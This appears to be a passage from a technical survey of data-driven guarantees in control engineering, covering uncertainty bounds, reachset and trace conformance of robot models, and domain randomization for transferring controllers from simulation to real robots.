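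*Sign-Perturbed Sums* (2018) extends this reasoning to linear regression models. For each candidate parameter, the method computes the prediction errors and flips their signs at random many times. If the candidate is the true value and the noise is symmetric around zero, the original errors should look like the flipped ones. The method computes a weighted sum of each set of errors and rejects the candidate if the sum for the original set is among the largest. Carè, Weyer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Signed-Perturbed Sums Estimation of ARX Systems* that the accepted candidates include the true value with exactly the chosen probability for any finite amount of data, even when the next output depends on past outputs. The user doesn't need to know how large the noise is, but a sensor that always reads slightly high would break the symmetry.

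### Bounds when the form of the equation is unknown

Sometimes an engineer doesn't know which equation to fit. For example, there may be no known formula for how braking force depends on speed and temperature. *Gaussian process regression* estimates a whole function $f$ from noisy values. At every point $x$ it gives a prediction $\mu_N(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_N(x)$, which is small near the $N$ data points and larger elsewhere. A *kernel* $k(x,x')$ determines how closely the values of $f$ at $x$ and $x'$ are related.

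The standard deviation comes from treating $f$ as a random draw, whereas a plant has one fixed $f$, and the bound has to hold for that one. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $x$ at once,

$$|f(x)-\mu_N(x)| \leq \beta_N\,\sigma_N(x), \qquad \beta_N = B + R\sqrt{\log\det(K_N+\bar\lambda I) - 2\log\delta}.$$

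Here $B$ is a scalar, not the matrix of the linear model. $K_N$ contains the kernel values between data points, $R$ limits how heavy the tails of the noise are, and $\bar\lambda$ is the larger of 1 and the noise variance used in the regression. The engineer has all of these except $R$ and $B$ after choosing a kernel and collecting the data.

$B$ is an upper limit on the *norm* of $f$, which measures how large and wiggly the function is relative to the kernel. For a common bell-shaped kernel of height 1, a function that falls from +1 to −1 over one length scale has a norm of at least 2.25. One that falls as far over a tenth of that distance has a norm of at least 20. An engineer who sets $B = 5$ therefore rules out the steeper function before seeing any data.

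Earlier valid bounds were so loose that many engineers replaced $\beta_N$ with a constant of their own choice. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the guarantee is then lost. Their bound is tighter because it uses the collected data. It still requires the right kernel, but engineers usually fit the kernel's length scale to the same data. Fiedler and colleagues prove that the bound worsens only gradually under some errors in the kernel, but leave the general problem open.

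### Reachable sets computed directly from data

An engineer can also go from recorded data to a reachable set without choosing a single model. Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data*, do this for linear systems. They put the recorded states into a matrix $X_-$, the inputs into $U_-$ and the states one step later into $X_+$. If the disturbances $W$ were known, $A$ and $B$ would follow from

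$$X_+ - W = [A\ \ B]\begin{bmatrix} X_- \\ U_- \end{bmatrix}.$$

Since only a limit on $W$ is available, the algorithm solves the equation for all allowed disturbances at once:

$$\mathcal M_\Sigma = (X_+ - \mathcal M_w)\begin{bmatrix} X_- \\ U_- \end{bmatrix}^{\dagger}.$$

$\mathcal M_w$ contains every allowed disturbance sequence, and $\dagger$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which gives the least-squares solution. The resulting set of models, $\mathcal M_\Sigma$, is a *matrix zonotope*, a zonotope whose centre and generators are matrices. To find the next reachable set, the algorithm multiplies the current one by every model in $\mathcal M_\Sigma$ and adds the disturbances. If the data are varied enough for the inversion and the limit on the disturbances is correct, the computed set contains every state that the real system can reach.

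This formula averages the three braking readings and their possible errors. With an error limit of 0.3 m/s², it gives 4.67 ± 0.3, or 4.37 to 4.97 m/s², and a stopping distance of up to 11.5 m. The range is wider than 4.6 to 4.8 because it includes combinations of errors that can't have occurred together. The three readings would still disagree after being corrected for them. Alanwar and colleagues exclude these combinations with *constrained* matrix zonotopes, which give 4.6 to 4.8 here. In their example with five states, using them increased the computing time from about 0.008 s to 12 s.

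Later work tries to reduce this computation or get tighter sets from better data. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Optimal Input Design* (2026) chooses inputs that make the recordings more informative. *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) slows the growth in the number of generators, but assumes a known bound on the disturbances.

For nonlinear systems, Alanwar and colleagues fit a local linear model and widen its predictions by the largest error found in the data. They add a further margin for points between the data, proportional to the distance to the nearest data point and to the *Lipschitz constant* $L^*$, the steepest slope the unknown function can have. In a simulated chemical reactor, the algorithm for linear systems failed to enclose the true reachable set because the reactor isn't linear. The guarantee therefore depends on choosing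 the right model class and constants.

The nonlinear method was also tested on a small autonomous car, using recordings of the same car from other driving scenarios. The inputs were velocity and steering angle, a motion-capture system measured position, and the assumed disturbance limit was 0.05 in each of the two coordinates. The computed sets enclosed the car's true trajectory. This is encouraging, but each set covered only a single step, so errors could not accumulate. The result also doesn't show that the disturbance always stays within 0.05.

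### The constants behind the guarantees

Data can show that the assumed noise limit, Lipschitz constant or function norm is too small, but no finite amount of data can show that it is large enough. The largest measurement error may not have occurred yet. The unknown function may also have a narrow spike between two data points, which would not affect any recorded value.

Estimating a constant from the data doesn't remove this weakness. Alanwar and colleagues suggest estimating $L^*$ by the steepest slope between any two data points, which can be a good approximation if the data are evenly spread. But without noise this slope can never exceed $L^*$, so any error makes the estimate too low, which is unsafe. *Set Membership identification of linear systems with guaranteed simulation accuracy* estimates an unknown noise limit as the first of four steps, and its guarantee also depends on the estimate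 being large enough.

Engineers can sometimes justify a constant from other knowledge. A sensor's tested specification may limit its error, and physics may limit how sharply a force can change. The function norm is harder to justify. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) examines algorithms that tune a controller on the running system and try only settings that are safe according to such a bound. It concludes that deriving a limit on the norm from reasonable prior knowledge currently appears impossible in practical cases. In one of its experiments, the assumed norm of 2.5 was wrong, and 1,338 of 10,000 runs failed, although the chosen $\delta = 0.01$ should have allowed only about 100 failures.

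Assuming a huge norm isn't a good solution either, because the algorithm may then be unable to certify any new setting as safe. How much this caution widens the uncertainty intervals depends on the bound, though. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) compares a Gaussian process bound with one that uses optimisation to find the highest and lowest values consistent with the data. The table gives the average width of the intervals for data on a grid.

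| Assumed noise limit | Assumed norm | Width with optimisation | Width with Gaussian process bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,200 | 20.3 | 1,090 |
| 5 | 2,400 | 24.4 | 2,158 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 36.4 | 1,367 |
| 10 | 2,400 | 42.2 | 2,690 |

Doubling the norm widens the optimised interval by only 20%, so an engineer can choose a generous value for it. Doubling the noise limit widens the interval by 79%. Unlike the Gaussian process bound, the optimised interval requires a hard limit on the noise.

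More recent methods replace these constants with other assumptions. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm from data and treats it as a local quantity, so that the method doesn't have to be cautious everywhere just because the function is rough in one region. It still assumes that the function belongs to the family defined by the kernel. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives statistical guarantees for its norm estimate and reports a test of its algorithm on a real inverted pendulum, a rod balanced upright. Because of the spike argument, any such guarantee requires an assumption about how the unknown function resembles functions that the method can sample.

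*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) recommends LoSBO, an algorithm whose safety depends on a Lipschitz constant and a noise limit instead of the norm. Both assumptions are also unproven, but an engineer is more likely to be able to justify them. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (Liu and Kok, 2025) bounds the expected extremes of the function instead of scaling the standard deviation. An expected extreme is an average over possible functions, so it gives weaker support for a claim about one plant.

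*Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) extends set-membership methods to noise without a hard limit. It assumes *sub-Gaussian* noise, which can be arbitrarily large but whose large values are at least as rare as those of some Gaussian distribution. The resulting set contains the true parameters with high probability. This assumption is more realistic for many sensors, but it is hard to check from a short recording, which contains few large errors.

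### Designing a controller for the whole set

A *robust controller* works for every model in the uncertainty set. For example, a system $x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + w_t$ might have an estimated $a$ of 1.2, so that deviations grow by 20% per step without control. The controller applies $u_t = -k x_t$, which changes the growth factor to $a - k$. If $a$ is exactly 1.2, the stabilising controller that uses the least energy has $k \approx 0.37$ and a growth factor of 0.83.

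If the data only establish that $a$ lies between 0.9 and 1.5, the true value could be 1.5. The energy-saving controller would then leave a growth factor of 1.13, and deviations would grow without limit. A controller with $k = 0.7$ has a growth factor between 0.2 and 0.8 for every value in the range, but if $a$ is actually 1.2, this controller uses about 48% more energy than necessary. If the range for $a$ had a width of 2 or more, no single $k$ would stabilise every model in it.

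Dean and colleagues bound this cost for linear systems in general. Let $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ be the error bounds for the two matrices, $K_\star$ the best controller for the true system, and $M$ the factor by which that controller's closed loop amplifies disturbances in the worst case. If $(\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B\|K_\star\|)M$ is at most 1/5, their robust controller stabilises the true system, and its cost exceeds the optimum by at most a fraction

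$$5\,(\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B \|K_\star\|)\,M.$$

At the limit of this condition, the cost could be twice the optimum, and the excess shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ with more data. In a simulated example, controllers designed for the best estimate alone often made the true system unstable, even with plenty of data. The robust method found a stabilising controller from few observations.

The "cost" in this theorem is a long-run average of squared deviations and control effort, so the bound doesn't guarantee that any single run is safe. Because Gaussian disturbances can be arbitrarily large, an engineer who wants a guarantee for individual runs has to assume a limit on the disturbances or accept a small probability of violation.

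## Checking that a physical system conforms to its model

A robust controller protects a physical system only if the system behaves like some model in the uncertainty set. Engineers can define "behaves like" in several ways, called *conformance relations*. A stricter relation lets more properties carry over from the model to the system, but makes a conforming model harder to find. *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) surveys these relations and gives advice on which to choose.

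A model with a disturbance set allows many runs from the same starting state and inputs. The sequence of outputs from one run is a *trace*. A safety proof about all the model's traces also covers the plant if the model can produce every trace that the plant can. The model may also allow traces that the plant never produces, though this makes the controller more cautious than necessary. In the extreme case, a model that allows every output conforms to any plant, but nobody can prove anything useful with it.

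### Relations from strict to loose

In a *simulation relation*, each plant state has a corresponding model state. Whenever the plant moves to a new state, the model can move to the corresponding one and produce the same output. A *bisimulation* requires the same in the other direction too. *Trace inclusion* ignores the internal states and requires only that the model can produce every output trace of the plant. *Reachset conformance* looks at each time step $k$ separately. The outputs that the plant $P$ can produce at that step must be among those that the model $M$ can produce:

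$$\mathcal Y_k(P) \subseteq \mathcal Y_k(M) \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, describe which properties these relations transfer.

| Relation | Properties that carry over to the plant |
|---|---|
| Bisimulation | Also those about available choices, such as "the car can always still stop" |
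| Simulation relation | Those that hold in every run, about states and outputs |
| Trace inclusion | Those that hold in every run, about outputs only |
| Reachset conformance | Those about which outputs are possible at each time, such as "the car never reaches the wall" |

Suppose a model describes a car braking from 10 m/s, with the car's speed as its output. The modelled brakes have an unknown but constant strength between 4 and 5 m/s². The real brakes start at 5 m/s² and drop to 4 after one second, so the real car is moving at 5 m/s after one second and 1 m/s after two. The model allows both speeds at those times, so the measurements agree with reachset conformance, but no single trace of the model contains both. In the model, a car moving at 5 m/s after one second has always stopped after two, and this property is false for the real car.

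In experiments by Lützow and colleagues, reachset-conformant models reproduced none of the new traces, although their reachable sets were nearly as large as those of trace-conformant models. Models that met the simulation relation covered new cases under all three relations the researchers tested, but for a simulated quadrotor their reachable sets were 67% larger per output dimension. An engineer who only needs to prove that a robot avoids an obstacle can therefore use reachset conformance and keep the smaller sets.

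### Why a margin lets a property carry over

Exact inclusion is often too strict a requirement for a simple model. Approximate simulation and bisimulation allow the outputs of the model and the system to differ by up to $\varepsilon$ throughout a run. A property then carries over to the system if the model satisfies it by a large enough margin.

*Signal temporal logic* is a language for specifications about quantities that change over time. Its *robustness* $\rho$ measures the margin by which a system's behavior satisfies or violates a specification. For the requirement that the distance $d$ to a wall is at least zero, the robustness at time $t$ is $d(t)$. For "always", $\rho$ is the smallest value over the period, and for "eventually" it is the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. If $\rho$ is positive, the specification holds.

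Suppose the outputs of plant and model never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, and no basic requirement changes by more than the output does. Then for any specification $\varphi$,

$$\rho(\varphi, y_P) \geq \rho(\varphi, y_M) - \varepsilon.$$

The proof starts with the basic requirements, whose values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ between plant and model. The operators that combine them take a minimum, take a maximum or reverse a sign. If every number in a list changes by at most $\varepsilon$, so do the smallest and the largest, and reversing a sign doesn't make the change any larger. Applying the operators one at a time therefore shows that the value of the whole specification also differs by at most $\varepsilon$. If the model meets the specification with robustness $\rho > \varepsilon$, the plant meets it too.

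The modelled car that stops 1 m before the wall has a robustness of 1 m. If the real car's position never differs from the model's by more than 0.6 m, the real car stays at least 0.4 m from the wall. But if it brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5, it needs another 2.5 m to stop, which is more than the 1 m margin. The comparison also has to include every quantity in the specification, because two cars whose positions stay within 0.6 m of each other may still have quite different speeds.

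When a value changes suddenly, a small timing error can make the system and its model differ greatly. Suppose a ball lands at 5 m/s and rebounds at 2.5 m/s, and the real ball bounces 10 ms later than the modelled one. During those 10 ms their velocities differ by about 7.5 m/s, although their heights differ by only about 5 cm. *Closeness in time and value* allows for such timing errors. Two traces are $(\tau, \varepsilon)$-close if each value in one has a counterpart in the other that is at most $\tau$ earlier or later and differs by at most $\varepsilon$. For systems with jumps, the definition also matches values by the number of jumps so far. The model then needs a margin in time as well. If the real car has to stop within 3 s and $\tau$ is 0.1 s, the modelled car has to stop within 2.9 s.

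This definition can lose the order of events. A steering wheel that twitches left and then right can be close to one that twitches right and then left, if both twitches fit within $\tau$. The *Skorokhod metric* rules this out by matching the traces through a single function $r$ that may stretch or compress time but never reverses it:

$$d(x,y) = \inf_r \max\Big(\sup_t |r(t)-t|,\ \sup_t |x(t)-y(r(t))|\Big).$$

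With this metric, the order of events also carries over, again subject to margins.

### How one-step errors grow

The margin theorem needs a bound on the error over a whole run, but engineers often measure the error over a single step. Suppose that, from any state, the plant's next state is within $\delta$ of the model's prediction. Suppose also that one step of the model's closed loop increases the distance between two states by at most a factor $L$. If plant and model are $e_k$ apart after $k$ steps, then

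$$e_{k+1} \leq L e_k + \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_n \leq \delta\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{n-1})$$

if they start together. With $\delta = 0.01$ m and $L = 1.05$, the error can reach about 26 m after 100 steps. With $L = 1$ it can reach 1 m, and with $L = 0.9$ it never exceeds 0.1 m.

The controller alone can determine whether $L$ is above or below 1. If $x_{k+1} = 1.05\,x_k + u_k$, then $L$ is 1.05 without control and 0.9 with the feedback $u_k = -0.15\,x_k$. Checking single steps therefore gives a tight bound on the error of a whole run with this feedback, but a nearly useless one over a long run without it. Even with $L = 1.05$, the error stays below 1 m for 36 steps, so the check may be good enough for a short manoeuvre. A stable loop can also have an $L$ above 1 in the ordinary distance, but engineers can often bring it below 1 by weighting positions and speeds differently.

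A model with a disturbance set can make up for the error at each step. If the model allows a disturbance of up to 0.01 m per step, it can match the plant's actual next state every time. Lützow and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, these matched steps form a complete trace of the model, so the plant conforms to the model over the whole run. But with $L = 1.05$, the reachable set extends 26 m to either side after 100 steps, and a set that wide would rarely help prove that a robot avoids an obstacle.

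### When the model gives probabilities

A random model gives a probability law for the next state instead of a set. The *total-variation distance* between two laws is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose this distance between plant and model is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action, and the same policy controls both. One can then pair the runs of the two systems so that runs which have been identical so far stay identical for another step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. After $t$ steps they have separated with probability at most $t\varepsilon$. If each of $H$ steps costs between 0 and $c$, the expected total costs satisfy

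$$|J_P - J_M| \leq c\,\varepsilon \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t = c\,\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, 100 steps and costs between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 4.95 out of a possible 100. This may be accurate enough for comparing average performance. By the same argument, the difference in crash probability is at most $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5 percentage points. A policy that crashes in 0.1% of the model's runs could therefore crash in up to 9.6% of the plant's runs.

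The bound also doesn't account for feedback, which might bring separated runs back together. Suppose both systems have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the model's predictions are off by 1 mm. The total-variation distance is then about 0.04 per step. After 100 steps, the bound on the difference in crash probability is 98 percentage points, even though a stabilising controller might make the 1 mm error harmless.

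*Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) compares two systems by their probabilities, such as the probability that each reaches a given region, so their runs don't need to be matched one by one. It tests the comparison statistically, with a stated confidence.

### Searching for a counterexample

In a *conformance test*, an engineer chooses a starting state and inputs, applies them to both the plant and its model, and compares the outputs. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) turns the choice of inputs into a search for a case where the outputs differ too much. It uses existing tools that search for violations of a logical formula, and these tools found such cases. The method can also look for the smallest tolerance that two systems meet. This search is efficient because systems that are close under one tolerance are also close under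 any larger one.

Each comparison between a model and a physical system requires running the system, so a good search for mismatches needs few comparisons. *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* (Rausch and Oehlerking, 2018) describes a procedure for automated driving that uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each test using a statistical model of the results so far.

No finite number of test runs can prove that a system conforms to its model, though a single run can refute it. A car may brake as the model predicts in a thousand tests and then deviate from the prediction at a steering angle that nobody tried. To draw conclusions beyond the recorded runs, an engineer has to assume something about the cases between them. Sadraddini and Belta (2018), in *Formal Guarantees in Data-Driven Model Identification and Control Synthesis*, assume that the system is continuous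 in a mild sense and use this to derive a model that contains all its possible behaviour. Other researchers settle for a statistical bound on new cases, or keep checking conformance while the system operates.

A plant can also pass a test that it should fail. An over-approximation of the reachable set is cautious in a safety proof but not in a conformance test, because a measured output may lie in the larger set even though the model can't produce it. A more precise tool might later rule out an output that the plant actually produced. *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) therefore notes that strict conformance for nonlinear models requires a set that lies inside the true reachable set. Lützow and colleagues get such a set from a linear approximation. They add enough extra disturbance to the nonlinear model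 that it can reproduce everything the approximation can.

### Fitting conformant models to real robots

Engineers can enforce conformance during system identification by choosing the smallest disturbance sets for which every measured output lies in the model's reachable set. If the sizes of these sets are the only unknowns in a linear model, the problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly even with many measurements.

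Set-membership identification looks for one true value, so it used the three braking readings to narrow the braking strength to between 4.6 and 4.8 m/s². Reachset-conformant identification can instead treat the braking strength as varying from stop to stop, and without measurement noise it then needs the full range of the readings, 4.5 to 4.9 m/s². Liu and colleagues point out that set-membership methods often find no consistent parameters for real robot arms, so engineers have to raise the assumed noise limits by hand.

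Liu and colleagues tested their own approach on a Schunk arm with six joints. The arm followed random trajectories for 33 minutes and 20 seconds while the controller recorded the joint positions every 4 ms. They treated almost every recorded moment as the start of a new test, which gave 497,880 heavily overlapping test cases per joint. They then compared models with and without the observer (the software that estimates speed from position) and the delay of one 4 ms cycle in each direction between controller and joint.

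An optimiser used each model to design the controller with the smallest guaranteed tracking error. The results for the first joint show how much the model mattered. A controller with a higher natural frequency reacts more strongly to an error.

| Discrete-time model of the first joint | Disturbance in acceleration needed to fit the recordings (rad/s²) | Natural frequency chosen by the optimiser (rad/s) | After a new run on the robot |
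|---|---|---|---|
| Arm only | 2.20 | 98 | No feasible controller |
| Arm and observer | 1.73 | 40 | No feasible controller |
| Arm and delay | 1.78 | 35 | New data fit the model |
| Arm, observer and delay | 0.76 | 19 | New data fit the model |

When the models left out the delay, the optimiser chose corrections so strong that the real robot became unstable. These models had conformed to every test case, but the recordings came from a hand-tuned controller with a natural frequency of 20 rad/s, under which the delay did little harm. The new controller made the robot behave in ways that the recordings didn't contain. Liu and colleagues add that reachset conformance doesn't transfer stability from the model to the physical system in any case.

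Liu and colleagues' remedy is to repeatedly run the new controller on the robot, add the data if the model doesn't conform to them, and design the controller again. With the most detailed model, all six joints passed after one round. But each round checked only one validation trajectory, so passing is much weaker evidence than a proof for all trajectories. The procedure can also require running an unstable controller on real hardware, which Liu and colleagues recognise as a danger to the robot and its operator.

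Later work extends the method to larger and more complicated models. The linear program of Liu and colleagues describes each reachable set by its flat faces, and a zonotope with 100 generators in six dimensions can have about 150 million of them. *Scalable Reachset-Conformant Identification of Linear Systems* presents a method that finds the same optimal result without computing the faces. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) covers nonlinear models, including ones whose equations the engineer doesn't know.

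Lützow and colleagues also used recordings from a KUKA KR300 industrial robot. They kept the existing equations of the robot's motion and adjusted only the sizes of the disturbances, using 200 recorded windows of five steps each. They had seven sizes to adjust for reachset and trace conformance. A theorem guarantees that, on average over such data sets, the model conforms to at least $1 - 7/201$, or 96.5%, of new windows. With 24 adjustable sizes, the guarantee would fall to 88%, so a more flexible model needs more data for the same guarantee. In the experiments, the average share of new windows the model conformed to met such bounds to within about one percentage point.

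The guarantee requires that new windows come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so it doesn't cover changed operating conditions. It also applies only to the filtered measurements, which may differ from the robot's true motion. Because friction changes very steeply when a joint is almost at rest, the computed bounds on the linearisation error also grew without limit over several steps for the models that met the simulation relation.

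### Learning a simulation relation with neural networks

*Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations* (Nadali, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses an approximate simulation relation to transfer a controller from a source system, such as a simple model, to a target system. The method chooses the target's inputs so that the target matches whatever the source does, whereas a safety proof requires the model to match whatever the plant does.

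The method trains two networks. $\mathcal K$ takes the states of both systems and the source's input, and computes an input for the target. $V$ gives each pair of states a score between 0 and 1. A pair belongs to the relation if it scores at least 0.5 and the two outputs are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Whenever a pair belongs to the relation, the next pair must too. The outputs then stay within $\varepsilon$ forever, and any property that the source meets with a margin larger than $\varepsilon$ also holds for the target.

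Training can check only finitely many pairs, so the method places them on a grid with spacing $e$. Each grid point has to score at least $0.5 + \eta$ or less than $0.5 - \eta$. Every other pair lies within $e/2$ of a grid point. If $L_V$ is the steepest slope of $V$, the condition

$$L_V\,\frac{e}{2} \leq \eta$$

ensures that no pair between grid points falls on the wrong side of 0.5. Two similar *validity conditions* cover the score and the difference between outputs after the next step. If training ends with all the conditions satisfied, the relation is proved for every pair, and no separate verification is necessary.

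Nadali and colleagues transferred a controller between two vehicle models with a tolerance of 0.02, using a grid of 50 million pairs and 20 minutes of training. For a double inverted pendulum with a tolerance of 0.05, training took 12 hours. With $L_V$ at 13.3 and a spacing of 0.015, the left side of the pendulum's condition was 0.09975, just under the limit of 0.1. A suitable relation may still exist even if training fails to satisfy the conditions.

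Both examples transferred a controller from one simulated system to another. On a physical target, the same procedure would mean putting the machine into each state on the grid and recording its next state. At 10 seconds per trial and with only one source input for each pair, the vehicle's grid would take about 16 years. The proof also requires Lipschitz constants for both systems. Nadali and colleagues suggest estimating unknown constants from samples, but these estimates can again be too low.

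## Training controllers across randomized simulators

Engineers who train robot policies often don't prove any conformance relation. They train the policy on many simulators that differ from one another, and hope that a policy which copes with all of them will also cope with the real robot. This method, *domain randomization*, repeats a few steps:

1. Choose which parameters vary, such as masses, friction, motor delays or sensor noise, and a range for each.
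2. At the start of each episode, draw a random value for every parameter and set up a simulator with these values.
3. Run the policy in this simulator and record its score.
4. Adjust the policy to raise its average score, and go back to step 2.

If $\xi$ stands for the parameters, $p$ for their distribution and $J(\pi,\xi)$ for the expected score of policy $\pi$ in simulator $\xi$, training looks for

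$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim p}\,[J(\pi,\xi)].$$

*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) reports that drawing the simulator's parameters once per episode is the most common choice, although it has no rigorous theoretical justification. Redrawing them at every step can create artificial motion. For example, if the cubes in a stack changed size during an episode, they would intersect or lose contact.

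Because the objective is an average, the best policy may fail in some of the simulators. Suppose a car approaches a wall at 10 m/s, and its brakes decelerate it by anything from 4 to 5 m/s², with every value equally likely. The policy sets the distance from the wall, between 10 and 13 m, at which the car starts braking. It loses 1 point per metre of that distance and 3 points for a collision. The best average score comes from braking 12.25 m away, and the car then hits the wall in about 8% of the simulators. Braking at 12.5 m would avoid every collision but score 0.005 points lower on average. A penalty of 4 points would make 12.5 m the best distance, but in a complicated task it's hard to know in advance how large the penalty must be.

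Training controllers in randomized simulators is an older idea than deep learning. Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to simulated sensors and actuators in 1995. Muratore and colleagues consider this arguably the first sim-to-real transfer in robotics. Later methods vary the simulator's parameters directly. Tobin and colleagues used randomization to transfer neural networks to the real world in 2017, and Peng and colleagues trained a robotic arm to push an object in 2018. Also in 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate objects, using simulators that varied friction and the objects' appearance.

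### Choosing the ranges

Parameter ranges that are too narrow may exclude the real robot, but widening them makes the task harder to learn. For a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube in 2019, OpenAI chose the ranges with an algorithm that widened each one until the policy's score dropped by more than a set threshold. The final ranges therefore show what the policy can handle in simulation, but they are not evidence about the robot's actual friction or mass.

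Engineers can also fit the ranges to real data. They run the policy on the robot, compare the recorded and simulated motion, shift the distribution of parameters to reduce the mismatch, and train again. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) reports that this took very few real trials. It also reports that training on a very wide distribution was much more difficult and more likely to fail than starting with a cautious one and updating it.

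Another group of methods changes the objective. Worst-case training maximises the lowest score over all the simulators, so the car above would brake at 12.5 m. A milder version maximises the average score over the worst-scoring share of simulators. In adversarial training, a second learner applies disturbances to make the policy fail. Muratore and colleagues warn that an adversary without limits can always create situations in which no policy succeeds, so engineers also have to tune a limit on its strength.

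### What theory says about the average

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, bound how much a policy loses because it was trained on a whole family of simulators instead of the real system. They assume that training finds the policy with the best average score, and that the real system is exactly one of the simulators, though nobody knows which. The loss is the difference between the best possible score on the real system and the policy's score there. For $M$ simulators and a task of $H$ steps, the loss is at most of the order of

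$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)},$$

where $D$ is a limit on the expected number of steps that a suitable policy needs to get from any state to any other. Ignoring the logarithm, a task 100 times as long has 10 times the loss, so the loss per step shrinks.

The proof uses a second policy that learns about the system while it acts and loses at most $C$ points in every simulator. The trained policy has the lowest average loss, so its losses over all $M$ simulators add up to at most $MC$. None of these losses is negative, so the loss in any single simulator is also at most $MC$. With 100 simulators and $C = 2$, the trained policy might lose nothing in 99 of them and 200 points in the last, which could be the simulator that matches the physical system.

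The result also depends on memory. A policy that stores its past observations can infer which simulator it's in, for example from how quickly the car slows down, and adjust. Without memory, the loss can grow in proportion to $H$ in the worst case.

The limit $D$ is the important assumption for safety. It's reasonable for a robot arm that can always move back to where it was, but no finite $D$ exists for a system that can be destroyed, such as a drone that can't fly back to its starting point after a crash. Chen and colleagues prove that without this assumption, the loss can be proportional to $H$, which is the same order as the worst possible loss. Their positive results therefore cover only systems that can recover from every mistake.

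When parameters vary continuously, the family of simulators is infinite, and the main term of the bound is divided by the share of simulators that are close to the real system. With ten independent parameters, doubling the width of every parameter's range cuts this share by a factor of 1,024. Wider ranges are more likely to include the real system, but they weaken the bound. If all the simulators lack a real car's brake delay, the theorem doesn't apply to that car, however many simulators the engineer draws.

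### Simulation optimization bias

A policy's score in simulation also tends to be too high, because the optimizer chose the policy for its high score in those particular simulators. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the *simulation optimization bias*. For training on $n$ sampled simulators it is

$$b_n = \mathbb E\Big[\max_\pi \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n J(\pi,\xi_i)\Big] - \max_\pi \mathbb E_\xi[J(\pi,\xi)] \ \geq\ 0.$$

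Suppose half of all cars have strong brakes and half have weak ones. Braking late scores 10 with strong brakes and 0 with weak ones, while braking early scores 7 with both. Braking early is therefore better over all cars, averaging 7 points to 5. But with one random simulator, an optimizer chooses late braking half the time and measures 10, and chooses early braking the other half and measures 7. Its measured score averages 8.5, while the best policy averages 7 over all cars, so the bias is 1.5 points. The policies it chooses average only 6 over all cars. The bias falls to 0.75 with two simulators and to about 0.38 with three.

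Training on more simulators reduces the bias from an unlucky sample, but not the effect of an error that all the simulators share. If they all model the floor as softer than real floors, a policy can learn a way of pushing off that no real floor allows, and this will still earn reward in any simulators added with the same floor.

The training algorithm SPOTA, from the same work, estimates how much a policy may lose on simulators it hasn't seen. It trains a candidate policy on one set of simulators, then trains several reference policies on other sets and measures how much better they do there. If a statistical upper bound on the average difference is above a chosen limit, SPOTA starts again with more simulators. The resulting guarantee is approximate and covers only the average loss on systems drawn from the same distribution as the simulators, and a real robot may not be such a system.

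Muratore and colleagues tested policies on a tilting plate that balances a ball and on a cart that balances a pole. Each policy got 40 trials of 4 seconds on the plate and 10 trials of 8 seconds on the cart. Policies trained on a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but on hardware they succeeded in only two trials with the ball and none with the pole. Policies trained with randomization mostly transferred. This is good evidence that randomization helps on these two machines, but the trials only tested balancing for a few seconds and did not test safety over long operation.

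### Penalizing disagreement between simulators

Later methods with proofs often treat safety as a separate constraint. The policy receives a score for the task and a cost for unsafe behaviour, and its expected total cost must stay within a budget $d$. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) cites several worst-case algorithms with proofs for this problem, but argues that they are hard to scale. One difficulty is that the simulator with the worst score may not have the highest cost.

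SPiDR keeps domain randomization and adds a penalty to the cost. Let $C_\xi(\pi)$ be the expected cost in simulator $\xi$, with each later step weighted by another factor of $\gamma < 1$. Let $W_\xi(s,a)$ be the distance between the simulator's distribution of next states and the real one, after action $a$ in state $s$. Then

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \leq \mathbb E_\xi\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb E_\xi\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)}\big[W_\xi(s,a)\big],$$

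where $L$ is the steepest rate at which the expected future cost changes with the state, and the last average covers the states and actions that the policy encounters in the simulator. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front is $99L$, so even small errors per step can add a lot of cost.

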